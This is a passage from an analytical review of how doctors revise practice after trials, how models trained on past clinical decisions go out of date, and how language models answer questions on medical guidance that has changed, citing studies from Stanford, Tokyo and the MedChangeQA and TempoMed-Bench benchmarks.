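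The American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) describes a commentary that accompanied the study. According to the commentary, abandoning a practice had no agreed name, and hospitals should phase in new practices gradually while they wait for confirmation. Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand had, in effect, done so. None of the 49 intensive-care units in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* used intensive insulin before or after NICE-SUGAR, so they had nothing to abandon. Nine of the units had taken part in the trial. After the results, five of these loosened their glucose control slightly and four tightened it slightly, so taking part seems to have had little influence.

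### What made the difference

No study separates the possible reasons for the gap between the two cases, but some are more plausible than others.

Patients could act on the hormone results themselves. The figures count prescriptions that pharmacies filled, so any fall in them includes women who stopped after reading the news, whatever their doctors thought. Sedated patients in intensive care can't question their insulin treatment. Some of the fastest recorded changes in practice may therefore owe as much to patients as to experts.

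Drug companies also cut their promotion of hormone therapy after the trial report. According to *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004), they spent 71 million dollars on it in the quarter before the report, equivalent to about 350 dollars a year for every doctor in the country. Nine months later they had cut this spending by 37% and stopped advertising to consumers, and prescriptions were down 32%. The paper claims only that the reduced promotion may have contributed to the fall in prescriptions. That caution is right, because companies had reason to stop advertising a product whose sales were falling. When they later promoted a low-dose version of Prempro, prescriptions for it rose modestly.

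The institutions that supported strict glucose control kept the old practice going. *Quantity Over Quality*, an article on hospital quality measures, reports that an American programme for improving surgical care adopted strict control as one of its measures after the Leuven trial. Two professional societies recommended it for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008, citing the highest grade of evidence, and non-surgical units took it up although the trial had enrolled only surgical patients. A doctor can quickly stop prescribing a pill, but changing a target that nurses follow around the clock and the hospital reports on probably takes a committee.

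The guideline writers moved quickly. The same two societies raised their glucose target to 140–180 mg/dL in 2009, the year of NICE-SUGAR, as *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* notes. The American College of Physicians advised against intensive insulin in 2011. But the records that Niven and colleagues used, which run to the end of 2012, show no response in practice to either recommendation.

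The message was also less clear than the one about hormones. Doctors had to raise a blood sugar target rather than stop a drug, and they could reasonably wonder which patients the result applied to. NICE-SUGAR included no children, for example, so researchers ran a separate trial in 713 children. They stopped it early because more insulin was unlikely to help and likely to harm, according to *The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, a review of sepsis research.

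Doxazosin, a third drug, helps to weigh these explanations. In 2000 researchers stopped giving it in ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure treatments, because it was riskier than a diuretic and no more effective. The women's health website EmpowHER reports that doxazosin use declined only modestly. The drug resembled hormone therapy in most of the ways that should matter: it was a pill for long-term use, the trial found harm, and doctors could prescribe something else. But it did not have millions of worried patients or as much press coverage. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that publicity matters more than the strength of the evidence.

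### What a doctor's own patients teach

The third premise concerns doctors' own experience as well as trials. Doctors see how their patients fare, and one might expect this to correct bad habits without any trial.

A study of warfarin shows how experts can go wrong when they revise their practice. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause clots and raises the risk of stroke about sixfold. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes by making clots less likely, but it causes some serious bleeds. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used health databases in Ontario to find doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while on warfarin. For each of 530 of these doctors, they compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation, one treated in the 90 days before the bleed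 and one in the 90 days after.

This design compares each doctor with himself or herself, so differences in caution between doctors don't distort the results. The team adjusted for differences in the patients' own risks of stroke and bleeding. As a check, they ran the same comparison for ACE inhibitors, a type of heart and blood pressure drug that doctors have no reason to avoid after a patient bleeds on warfarin.

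After the bleed, the odds that a doctor prescribed warfarin were 21% lower. *Predictors of warfarin use in atrial fibrillation in the United States* (Baczek, Chen and colleagues, 2012) reports a median rate of use of 49% across American studies, and a 21% drop in the odds would lower that to about 43%. The result is borderline, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.62 to 1.00. The drop was larger among patients treated longer after the bleed, so the effect did not fade with time. Prescribing of ACE inhibitors didn't change.

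The team also looked at doctors whose patient had suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin. Their prescribing did not change significantly.

One bleed should barely change a doctor's view of warfarin, because the trial results that established the drug already include bleeds. If 40 of 2,000 trial patients bled, or 2.00%, adding the doctor's patient makes it 41 of 2,001, or 2.05%. One stroke in a patient who wasn't given warfarin is equally uninformative. A doctor who responds to the bleed but ignores the stroke ends up prescribing less of a drug that doctors already underuse. Doctors probably react this way because the bleed follows from something they did, while the stroke looks like the disease taking its course.

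A later survey found the reverse of the Ontario pattern. Nicholls, Brehaut and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, asked 335 Canadian doctors about imaginary patients, including a 72-year-old woman who had already had a stroke and had fallen three times in the past year. Occasional falls are not a reason to withhold warfarin. Doctors who remembered a stroke in an untreated patient were more likely to keep prescribing it for her, while having seen a bleed made no difference. Only a third of the doctors approached replied, and they reported giving warfarin to 73% of new patients, more than most studies of actual prescribing find. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that what doctors report may differ from what they do. The Ontario study deserves more weight because it observed prescriptions, but neither study found that doctors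 learned equally from strokes and bleeds.

### When experience teaches reliably

Experts learn well from experience when feedback is prompt, frequent and unambiguous. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, knows what caused it, and will have many chances to do better. Most of the decisions in this section lack at least one of these conditions.

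| What the doctor might learn from | How soon it shows | How often | Is the cause clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar too low after insulin | within hours | about 3 patients in 100 on the first day | yes |
| Extra deaths from tight glucose control | up to 90 days | about 1 patient in 40 | no |
| Serious bleed on warfarin | months or years | rarely | usually, the drug gets the blame |
| Stroke without warfarin | months or years | rarely | no, the disease causes strokes anyway |

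If an intensive care unit treated 100 patients with tight blood sugar control and 100 with looser control, and the true death rates were those in NICE-SUGAR, it would expect 27 or 28 deaths in the tight group and 25 in the other. But the difference between the groups varies by chance with a standard deviation of about six deaths, so the tight group would have fewer deaths in roughly three out of ten such comparisons. With 1,000 patients in each group, the harmful treatment would still look better about one time in eleven. A real unit doesn't have two comparable groups, because it treats nearly everybody the same way. A model trained on one hospital's outcomes would have the same shortage of cases.

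The first row, on the other hand, meets all three conditions, and doctors still didn't act on it for years. Between the two trials, hypoglycaemia rose by 2.5% a quarter. Staff saw the low readings on their own monitors, but presumably accepted them because they believed that tight control saved lives. Hypoglycaemia fell only after NICE-SUGAR. So even with the clearest feedback, doctors needed a trial to learn how much it mattered.

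Mehta, Born and Fine (2021) point out in *How artificial intelligence can help us 'Choose Wisely'* that most feedback comes one patient at a time. In their example, a doctor deciding whether to order a scan for a headache knows that nearly all such patients turn out to be fine, but once saw one with a brain tumour. The doctor weighs that memorable case against the guideline, much as doctors weighed the bleed against the warfarin trials.

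### Years in practice

Doctors' performance often declines with years in practice, which suggests that they don't learn reliably from their patients. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 studies that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. Performance declined with experience in more than half of them (Ling, 2005, *Does Practice Make Perfect?*). Fifteen of the studies found that doctors longer in practice were less likely to follow standards for diagnostic tests and screening. Niteesh Choudhry called the results "paradoxical" in the Harvard Gazette (2005), since people generally assume that experience leads to better care.

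The paradox is smaller than it seems, because a study that scores doctors on current standards favours recent graduates, who learned those standards at medical school, while older doctors have to replace what they learned there. Robert Fletcher, a recently retired internist who co-wrote the review, told American Medical News (2005) that an older doctor can easily feel he is doing the right thing because patients like his experience and confidence. Patients' approval gives doctors prompt and frequent feedback, but it has little to do with whether a treatment is up to date. The review also acknowledged that judgment and humanity, which none of these studies measured, might improve with age.

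Later work on one outdated procedure suggests that established doctors do eventually change. Studies since 1984 have found that routine episiotomy, a cut to widen the vaginal opening during birth, benefits neither mothers nor babies. In *Cognitive Inertia and Technological Abandonment in Medicine*, Howard and Hockenberry (2014) use this case to illustrate what they call cognitive inertia, the persistence of beliefs despite contradictory evidence. Howard and Hockenberry (2019) later analyzed 1.66 million vaginal births in Pennsylvania. In 1994, ten years after the evidence began to appear, the average doctor there still made the cut in 54% of deliveries.

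The episiotomy rate then fell, and by 2012 it was about 12% nationally. Retirement alone can hardly explain this. If doctors deliver babies for 30 years, nobody practising in 1994 ever changed, and no newcomer ever performed an episiotomy, then 60% of doctors would have been new by 2012 and the rate would still have been about 22%. The comparison mixes one state with the whole country, but the assumptions exaggerate the effect of turnover, so many of the older doctors must have changed their minds.

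### Which channels carry the change

Nobody has measured the different routes to revision against each other, so any ranking of them rests on cases like these.

A trial started every revision described here, but the effects varied. One report on hormone therapy cut prescribing by a third within nine months, while trials of tight control and doxazosin changed practice little. Trials seem to give experts a reason to change, and the speed of the change seems to depend on publicity and on how easy the treatment is to stop.

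Colleagues probably come next, though the evidence is more indirect. Mehta and colleagues call it highly effective to show doctors how their ordering compares with that of their peers, which is feedback on decisions and requires no data on outcomes. In the survey of Canadian doctors, 93% of geriatricians would prescribe warfarin for the woman who had fallen three times, against 59% of internal medicine specialists and 38% of family doctors. Nearly all the doctors in each group would prescribe it for a similar patient who had not fallen. The gap between specialties for the woman who had fallen is far larger than the effect of a bleed in the Ontario study. It could come from training or from the patients each group sees, and the survey doesn't show which. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists colleagues and institutions among the six main sources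 of influence in 84 studies, but it counts the factors that researchers have examined and doesn't estimate their strength.

Guidelines alone change practice less than their authority suggests. Schuler and colleagues note that new ones often take several years to reach routine practice, and the revised glucose targets of 2009 had no visible effect within three years. Mehta and colleagues call campaigns that only publish recommendations an unreliable way to change a system, and report that reminders in ordering software usually change behaviour only a little. Guidelines have more effect when they are enforced, as glucose control was through a quality measure, though that practice turned out to be harmful. Regulators can go further. The US Food and Drug Administration approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in 2011, after trials found that it did not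 help patients live longer.

Staff turnover changes practice slowly, but it does not require persuading any doctor to change. With careers of about 30 years, about 3% of doctors are replaced each year. That could explain very little of the fall in hormone prescriptions, but it could have contributed noticeably to the decline in episiotomy over two decades. Turnover can be much faster within a single hospital, since teaching hospitals such as Stanford's replace many of their junior doctors every year.

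A doctor's own outcomes come last. In the one case here that measures their effect on prescribing, they moved doctors away from the evidence.

### What survives of the premise

The third premise needs rewording because it greatly overstates how much experts learn from their own patients. They learn mainly from trials on other people's patients, and this often takes years. The argument against imitation models is therefore sometimes weaker. A model trained on intensive-care records up to 2008 would have recommended tight glucose control in 2012, but many doctors would have done the same without it, so the model could hardly have caused them to keep the practice.

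Doctors can change their practice without first seeing colleagues do so. Prescriptions for hormone therapy began to fall in the months after a report of harm in the summer of 2002, and millions of women came off the drug. The 2020 announcement about dexamethasone likewise gave doctors guidance before there was any new practice to copy. A model trained on doctors' past decisions could have learned of either change only from the decisions they made after the news.

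## How fast models of clinical decisions age

Without retraining, an imitation model's suggestions gradually stop matching what doctors do. The most direct measurements of how fast this happens come from Stanford University Hospital, where researchers trained the same kind of model on records from different periods and tested each version on the same later patients.

### Hospital orders at Stanford

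Most hospital decisions end in an order, such as a blood test, a scan or a drug. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, used Stanford records of more than 74,000 patients from 2008 to 2014. After they dropped rare and routine items, 1,270 kinds of order remained. Their method, borrowed from online shopping, counts how often two items appear in a patient's record within 24 hours of each other. It then ranks all the orders by how strongly they are associated with a given diagnosis.

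The team made one ranking from 2009 records and another from 2012 records for each common admission diagnosis, and measured how similar the two were with a score called rank-biased overlap (RBO). For each depth k, take the top k orders on both lists and let A_k be the share they have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares over all depths:

RBO = Σ (1 − p) × p^(k−1) × A_k

The team set p to 0.98, so each depth counts 2% less than the one above it. The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. For chemotherapy, the two lists have different orders in first place (A_1 = 0) but share one of their top two (A_2 = 0.5) and eight of their top ten (A_10 = 0.8). The first ten depths have only 18% of the total weight, so the score also depends on orders well down the list.

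| Admission diagnosis | Orders shared by the 2009 and 2012 top tens | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 8 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 0.35 |
| Joint pain | 2 | 0.29 |

Chemotherapy follows written protocols, and patients received the same anti-nausea drugs with it in both years. The pneumonia list changed because of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, and each version suited its year. In 2009 doctors often tested pneumonia patients for viruses, isolated them and gave them the flu drug oseltamivir. By 2012 antibiotics had moved to the top of the list.

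The changes for joint pain are harder to interpret. In 2009 the prominent orders included tests of fluid from the joint, while in 2012 they included an intravenous opioid and the laxatives that patients on opioids need. Consultations with orthopaedic surgeons also became prominent, so medical teams may have started admitting patients whom surgeons used to admit. Some diagnoses had as few as 36 admissions a year, and lists based on so few patients would differ somewhat between years even if practice had not changed.

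Much of the change may have come from new doctors rather than from doctors changing their minds. In each year from 2009 to 2012, about a third of the clinicians who placed orders did not appear in the next year's records. If clinicians had left at random, only 30% of the 2009 group would have remained in 2012. The real share was probably higher, because trainees move on and senior doctors tend to stay.

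Chen and colleagues then tested how well the old records predicted new decisions. For every patient admitted in 2013, they gave the model the first four hours of the record and compared its ranking with the orders doctors placed over the next 24 hours.

| Training records | AUC | Top ten suggestions that doctors ordered | Recall, weighted towards rarer orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.888 | 29.8% | 2.4% |
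| 2012 | 0.922 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 2009 to 2012 | 0.919 | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| 2013 | 0.924 | 38.0% | 16.5% |

The 2013 row gives a rough ceiling, because its training records would not have been available in time. Compared with it, a one-year-old model loses very little. A four-year-old model loses more, though the loss in AUC (also called the c-statistic) still looks small, partly because most of the 1,270 orders are obviously irrelevant to any given patient and even an old model ranks them low. The loss is much larger in the last column, where the 2009 model found hardly any of the rarer orders that distinguish one patient's care from another's.

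Some of that loss occurs even when clinical reasoning hasn't changed. For example, after the hospital replaced one respiratory virus test with another, a model's suggestions of the old test counted as errors. Still, diagnoses with more stable order lists were easier to predict (correlation 0.63), which fits the explanation that changing practice makes old records less useful.

In a 2017 follow-up study, the Stanford group found that one month of 2012 records predicted 2013 orders better than all twelve months of 2009, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.88. Adding the older years to the 2012 records helped only when the researchers gave records less weight as they aged, with a half-life of about four months. With that half-life, a year-old record has an eighth of the weight of one from today, and a three-year-old record has 1/512. If the hospital admits the same number of patients every month,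 the latest year accounts for seven-eighths of the total weight.

The four-month half-life is much shorter than the 5.8 years in which half of American clinical guidelines went out of date, but the two figures measure different things. Guidelines go out of date when the evidence changes, while a hospital's orders also change with staff, software, seasons and epidemics, and the four-month figure reflects all of these. It also comes from one teaching hospital with an unusually large turnover of doctors, over years that began with a pandemic.

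Even the 2009 model matched doctors' decisions for the 2013 patients better than the order sets then in use at Stanford, which are checklists of orders for particular diagnoses. The model reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the order sets. A hospital that rejected the model as out of date and went back to its checklists would therefore have matched its doctors' decisions less well.

### Newer studies

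The Stanford records are now more than a decade old, and the method used on them only counted pairs of items. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* (Kurasawa, Waki and colleagues, 2025) used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict which of 44 diabetes drugs specialists at the University of Tokyo Hospital would prescribe next. The model receives the patient's age and sex, plus laboratory results and prescriptions from the past year. The team trained it on records from the two, five or ten years before 2022 and tested it on other patients' records from 2022.

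Pooled over all drugs, the AUC was 0.991 with two years of records, 0.993 with five and 0.992 with ten. Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that more recent records may be better, but the confidence intervals for five and ten years overlap, so the extra five years made no clear difference overall. Presumably the predictions depend mostly on the patient's own recent prescriptions. Most people with diabetes stay on the same drugs from one visit to the next, so a model can predict last month's drug again, whatever it learned about prescribing in 2013.

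The result was different for a new drug. Doctors at the hospital began prescribing a cheaper copy of the insulin lispro in 2020, so all three training sets contained the same 59 prescriptions of it, mixed with more and more older records:

| Years of training records | Share of records with the new insulin | AUC for the new insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23% | 0.945 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.799 |

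In the 2022 test records, doctors prescribed this insulin in 58 of 2,988 cases, or 1.9%. The models trained on five and ten years of data were right about it 98.1% of the time, the same as a model that never suggests it. The overall AUC of 0.99 does not show this. A high average over many drugs is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept up with a change in how doctors prescribe one of them.

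All three Tokyo models were trained on records up to the end of 2021, so the study shows how old records can outweigh new ones, but not how a model's performance declines when nobody updates it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured that decline by comparing older clinical prediction models with newly trained ones. The models were trained at Mass General Brigham in Boston and tested at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. After two years, a model trained on a single year of records had lost 11.5% of its performance at Duke, the largest short-term loss of the methods compared. A method that also draws on other datasets lost about 5.7%.

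This complicates the Stanford advice to prefer recent records. A model trained on one recent year may predict next year's decisions best but become outdated quickly, because it has also learned whatever was peculiar to that year. Adding older records may then help somewhat and do little harm. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, for example, a second year of training records improved the AUC, though by less than 1%.

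### When the record system changes

The steepest documented declines in model performance come from intensive care, and changes in treatment did not cause most of them. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict deaths among 21,877 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 the hospital switched to record software that stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for instance, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

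The AUC of one type of model fell by as much as 0.29, even though researchers retrained it every year on all earlier records. Those records contained many codes that were no longer used, and the model had not yet been trained on the new ones. Grouping the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that the old and new codes for heart rate counted as the same measurement, reduced the largest fall to 0.06.

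A 2015 change in diagnosis codes did similar damage at the same hospital. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) imitated two commercial tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by building their own models from the published lists of inputs. One model, trained on data from 2008–2010 with the inputs used by the software company Epic, had an AUC of 0.729 on patients from those years and 0.525 on patients from 2017–2019, which is barely better than guessing. A version without diagnosis codes fell only from 0.716 to 0.671, and one that used little more than vital signs fell from 0.723 to 0.707.

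Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found the same break in models that predict hospital deaths. Models did best on years that used the same version of the codes as their training records, even after the two versions were merged into broad categories. The dates in this dataset can be off by a year, so the break may look sharper than it was, but the conclusions held with three-year blocks.

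These models predict outcomes rather than doctors' decisions, so they are evidence only about the effects of changes in the input data. An imitation model that reads the same records would have the same problem, and its developers could fix much of it by matching old codes to new ones, without new evidence about treatment.

The sepsis study does contain one change in medical practice, and it affected the label. Researchers record the onset of sepsis partly from when doctors order antibiotics and take laboratory samples, so even this outcome label depends partly on doctors' decisions. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12, though patients may have fallen ill just as early as before.

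### How common are such changes?

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) looked for ageing in models of 242 outcomes, made up of 100 diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Their data covered about 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome in each year, they trained one model on the current year's records and another on the previous year's, and tested both on the current year. They counted a shift when the newer model's AUC was higher by a statistically reliable margin of more than 0.01.

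Of 1,010 such tests, 98 (9.7%) showed a shift for the population as a whole. Covid-19 explains most of them, since 62 fell in 2020. Before 2020, only 36 tests, about one in twenty, showed a shift, and 32 of those concerned laboratory results. Several of these shifts came from a change in the formula for kidney function. When the results from both formulas were merged into one outcome, the 2017 model was as good as the 2018 model again.

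The same study found a shift in at least one subgroup in 93% of tests. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the study's algorithm searches for the patients on whom the older model does worst, and it may use the outcome itself to define the group. With over a million people to search, it would be surprising if the algorithm often found no such group. The result is more useful as evidence that a small overall loss can be large for particular patients, as it was for the new insulin in Tokyo.

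Ji and colleagues also show why a hospital can't rely on its model's score alone to detect ageing. Fewer patients had colonoscopies in 2020, and the 2019 model for predicting them scored higher in 2020 than it had in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 records scored much higher still. The usual method, which compares a model's score with its earlier score, missed 61 of the 98 shifts.

Procedures are decisions, so some of these shifts are the kind that would degrade an imitation model. In 2019 the share of heart failure patients with an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, around the time Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, stopped paying for them. No trial had shown that the consultations were useless, and doctors may have kept seeing these patients but billed the visits under another name.

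In these studies, models aged at different rates. A model usually loses little performance in a year if neither the codes nor the conditions change. The Stanford model lost most of its ability to suggest the rarer orders over three or four years, and one software change can ruin a model within a year.

### Agreement with doctors and benefit to patients

The Stanford and Tokyo scores measure whether a model agrees with what doctors did later, not whether patients fared better, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

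The joint pain lists are an example. An intravenous opioid is among the top suggestions of the model trained on 2012 records, but not of the one trained on 2009 records. The 2012 model is more up to date in that it would match the doctors of 2013 better, but the study doesn't show that its patients would do better. Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked around 2012, and in 2016 the CDC urged doctors to prescribe less of these drugs for chronic pain. Hospital patients with severe pain are a different group, and some of them surely needed the drug. But a developer who chose the 2012 model for its higher score would have adopted the change in opioid use without asking whether it was a good one. Chen and colleagues also warn that common orders need not be good ones.

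Tight glucose control in intensive care is a clearer case because trials settled the question. An imitation model trained on records from 2008 would have matched the decisions of 2011 better than one trained on records from 2000, because the treatment had spread between those years and American units kept it up even after NICE-SUGAR. The 2000 model would have recommended tight control less often, so on this question it would have been safer to follow, although by the usual measure it was eleven years out of date.

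A model can also score well by using what doctors have already worked out. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that covered about 42.9 million hospital stays and used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. They had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, but they performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. If a nurse checks a patient every half hour, somebody is already worried, and a model can use that without any medical insight. The Pennsylvania primary-care model relied on earlier diagnoses in a similar way.

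Clinical guidelines can be used to test a model's suggestions without relying on what doctors do next. In a later study, Stanford researchers sorted 1,822 clinicians by whether more or fewer of their patients died within 30 days than expected. They trained one model on patients of the low-mortality clinicians, one on patients of the high-mortality clinicians, and one on patients of all the clinicians. For six common admission diagnoses, they compared the models' suggested orders and the hospital's hand-written order sets with lists drawn from clinical guidelines. The model trained on all the clinicians' patients reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the low-mortality clinicians' model and 0.65 to 0.77 for the order sets.

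This is the best evidence from Stanford that models that imitate doctors can learn good practice as well as common practice. It also suggests that choosing the doctors with the best results doesn't help much, although the model trained on the crowd had five times as many patients to learn from, which may be why it did better. The comparison varied the doctors and not the years, so it doesn't show whether an old model drifts away from guidelines as fast as it drifts away from doctors. Guidelines can also be wrong. A model that advised tight glucose control in 2008 would have agreed with them.

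### Can a model be better than the doctors it copies?

A model trained to predict an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a simple formula that predicted their judgments from the test scores. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists at diagnosing the patients, even on new cases.

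The explanation is consistency. A person who follows a sensible rule also gets tired, is distracted, or gives too much weight to the last patient. A formula fitted to many of that person's judgments keeps the rule and drops most of the noise. Let J be the expert's judgment, M the formula's prediction of it, and Y the truth about the patient. Let C be the correlation between J and M, which is high when the expert is consistent. If whatever the formula leaves out of J is pure noise, then:

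correlation(J, Y) = C × correlation(M, Y)

The formula correlates better with the truth than the expert does because the expert's consistency, C, is below 1. For example, if the expert's correlation is 0.40 and C is 0.8, the formula's correlation is 0.50.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished formulas fitted to experts' decisions from formulas fitted to outcomes, and noted that both beat human judges. He also argued that the exact weights hardly matter. In a graduate admissions example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the students, while an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college quality correlated 0.48. That formula doesn't copy the committee, so the result shows the value of consistency more than that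 of imitation.

Equal weights work because each input points in the right direction. For example, better grades go with better students. A medical reversal changes that direction. Judging by the NICE-SUGAR trial, a formula that consistently recommended tight glucose control was worse than a doctor who sometimes forgot it.

How long does the advantage last, then? Here is a made-up example. Doctors choose the right treatment for 90 patients in 100 and slip on the other ten, at random. A model trained on their decisions always shows the most common choice for each kind of patient, so at its training cutoff it is right for all 100. Then new evidence changes the right treatment for a share s of patients. If nobody retrains the model, it is now right for a share 1 − s. Suppose a fraction d of the doctors have switched to the new treatment, and that they still slip one time in ten. The doctors are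 right for a share:

0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × d × s

The two are equal when s = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9d). We can convert this to years by drawing a straight line between two figures for the Spanish guideline recommendations, of which 8% had lapsed after one year and about 22% after four.

| Doctors who have switched | Share of patients at which the model loses its lead | Reached after about |
|---|---|---|
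| All | 10% | a year and a half |
| Half | 18% | three years |
| A quarter | 31% | more than four years |

If the doctors slipped only three times in 100, the model's lead would be gone in under five months when all of them switch. Many recommendations lapse without changing what a patient should get, which would make the lead last longer in practice. But some departures from the rule aren't slips, which would make the lead smaller. For example, a doctor who skips the usual drug may know about an allergy that the model can't see. The Pennsylvania model, which learned from far more data than Goldberg's formulas, showed no sign of beating its experts when other clinicians reviewed its suggestions.

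Patients are also affected by how the errors are distributed, which the averages in the table don't show. When the model and the doctors are each right for 90 patients in 100, the doctors' errors are scattered, so they may be wrong about a patient at one visit and right at the next. The model's errors all fall on the patients whose treatment has changed, and it is wrong for all of them at every visit.

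The table also assumes that the model doesn't affect how quickly doctors switch. If doctors follow its advice, d stays near zero. Under the formula, the model then never loses its lead over them, however much the evidence has changed, because they make the same mistakes as the model plus a few slips of their own.

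## How language models handle guidance that has changed

Doctors and patients now ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, medical questions. These models also learn by imitation, but from text rather than expert decisions. Since 2025, several research teams have tested how the models answer questions on which the guidance has changed.

### What a language model imitates

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The training formula is the same as for an imitation model of clinical decisions, except that x stands for the text so far and a for the token that follows. The model therefore learns to write what people wrote, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, just as the clinical version has none for whether the patient recovered.

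The training text contains both old and new guidance. Suppose that 1,000 passages discuss whether to keep the blood sugar of intensive-care patients in the normal range, and that 700 recommend it while 300, written after the NICE-SUGAR trial, advise against it. If a question gave no date, a model that had only learned to predict text would recommend the normal range about 70% of the time. Old guidance can persist because more passages recommend it, even though the training data include the trial that overturned it.

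Medical text also has an advantage over hospital records because it can reflect a change before doctors adopt it. A trial report states which treatment did better, so a language model can learn of a reversal from the report, while a model trained on prescriptions can learn of it only after doctors prescribe differently. For example, a language model trained in 2012 would have had the looser glucose targets of 2009 in its training text. American intensive-care units had not yet followed those targets, so a model trained on their records would have learned to continue the earlier practice.

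Developers then train the model further by showing it example answers and adjusting it towards the replies that people or other models prefer. This can teach the model to favour current guidance, or simply to favour cautious or agreeable answers. Users can also paste a new guideline into the question.

For these reasons, results from language models do not apply directly to models of recorded decisions, such as the Stanford model of hospital orders. But they are relevant to the argument's fourth premise, which holds that only further expert decisions can correct an imitation model. This premise is too strong for language models, because a page of text might correct one before any doctor has changed a prescription. Researchers can measure how well this works.

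### Old answers to medical questions

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, updates many of them as new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses the abstracts of its reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each abstract into a question with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of these, which make up a test called MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may, though the benefit may be small. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 sets of verdicts by hand.

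Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 answered the questions without any supporting documents. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek V3. Random guessing would match the outdated verdict about a third of the time, because there are only three possible verdicts.

The mix of verdicts makes the result even harder to interpret. Cochrane's most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer. A model that always replied "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts and 31% of the current ones, while a model that always replied "supported" would match 30% and 43%. The first would look out of date and the second up to date, though neither would have any medical knowledge. The gap between the best and worst of the eight real models is smaller than the gap between these two. MedChangeQA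 shows that the real models answered such questions badly, but it is weak evidence that old reviews were the reason.

Vladika and colleagues also looked in the training data for a cause of the outdated answers. The developers of OLMo 2 published its training text, about 3 trillion tokens, so the team could search it for the title of every review. Older reviews appeared more often, with the average number of mentions falling almost steadily by year of publication, presumably because they have had more time to spread through other papers and websites. But OLMo 2, the model whose training text the team could inspect, gave the smallest share of outdated answers of the eight models. That fits poorly with the idea that frequent mentions of older reviews cause outdated answers.

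*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The team linked successive versions of guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic and wrote the questions from the recommendations that differed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors that neither version contains, and "I don't know". The distractors help separate outdated knowledge from ignorance. The team asked every question with the options in three different orders.

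| Model | Current | Outdated | Either distractor | Don't know | Outdated share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 82% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before "Don't know". The rows add up to less than 100% because some replies were invalid, including about 9% of GPT-5's.

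If a model picked at random among the three wrong recommendations, a third of its wrong choices would be outdated ones. For GPT-5 the share was 84%. This may overstate how strongly the model favors old guidance, because a language model wrote the other two wrong options, which may be easier to dismiss than something a medical society once recommended. Even so, this is much better evidence than MedChangeQA that superseded guidance persists in these models. The raw share of outdated answers can mislead, since GPT-4o has the lowest figure in the table largely because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions.

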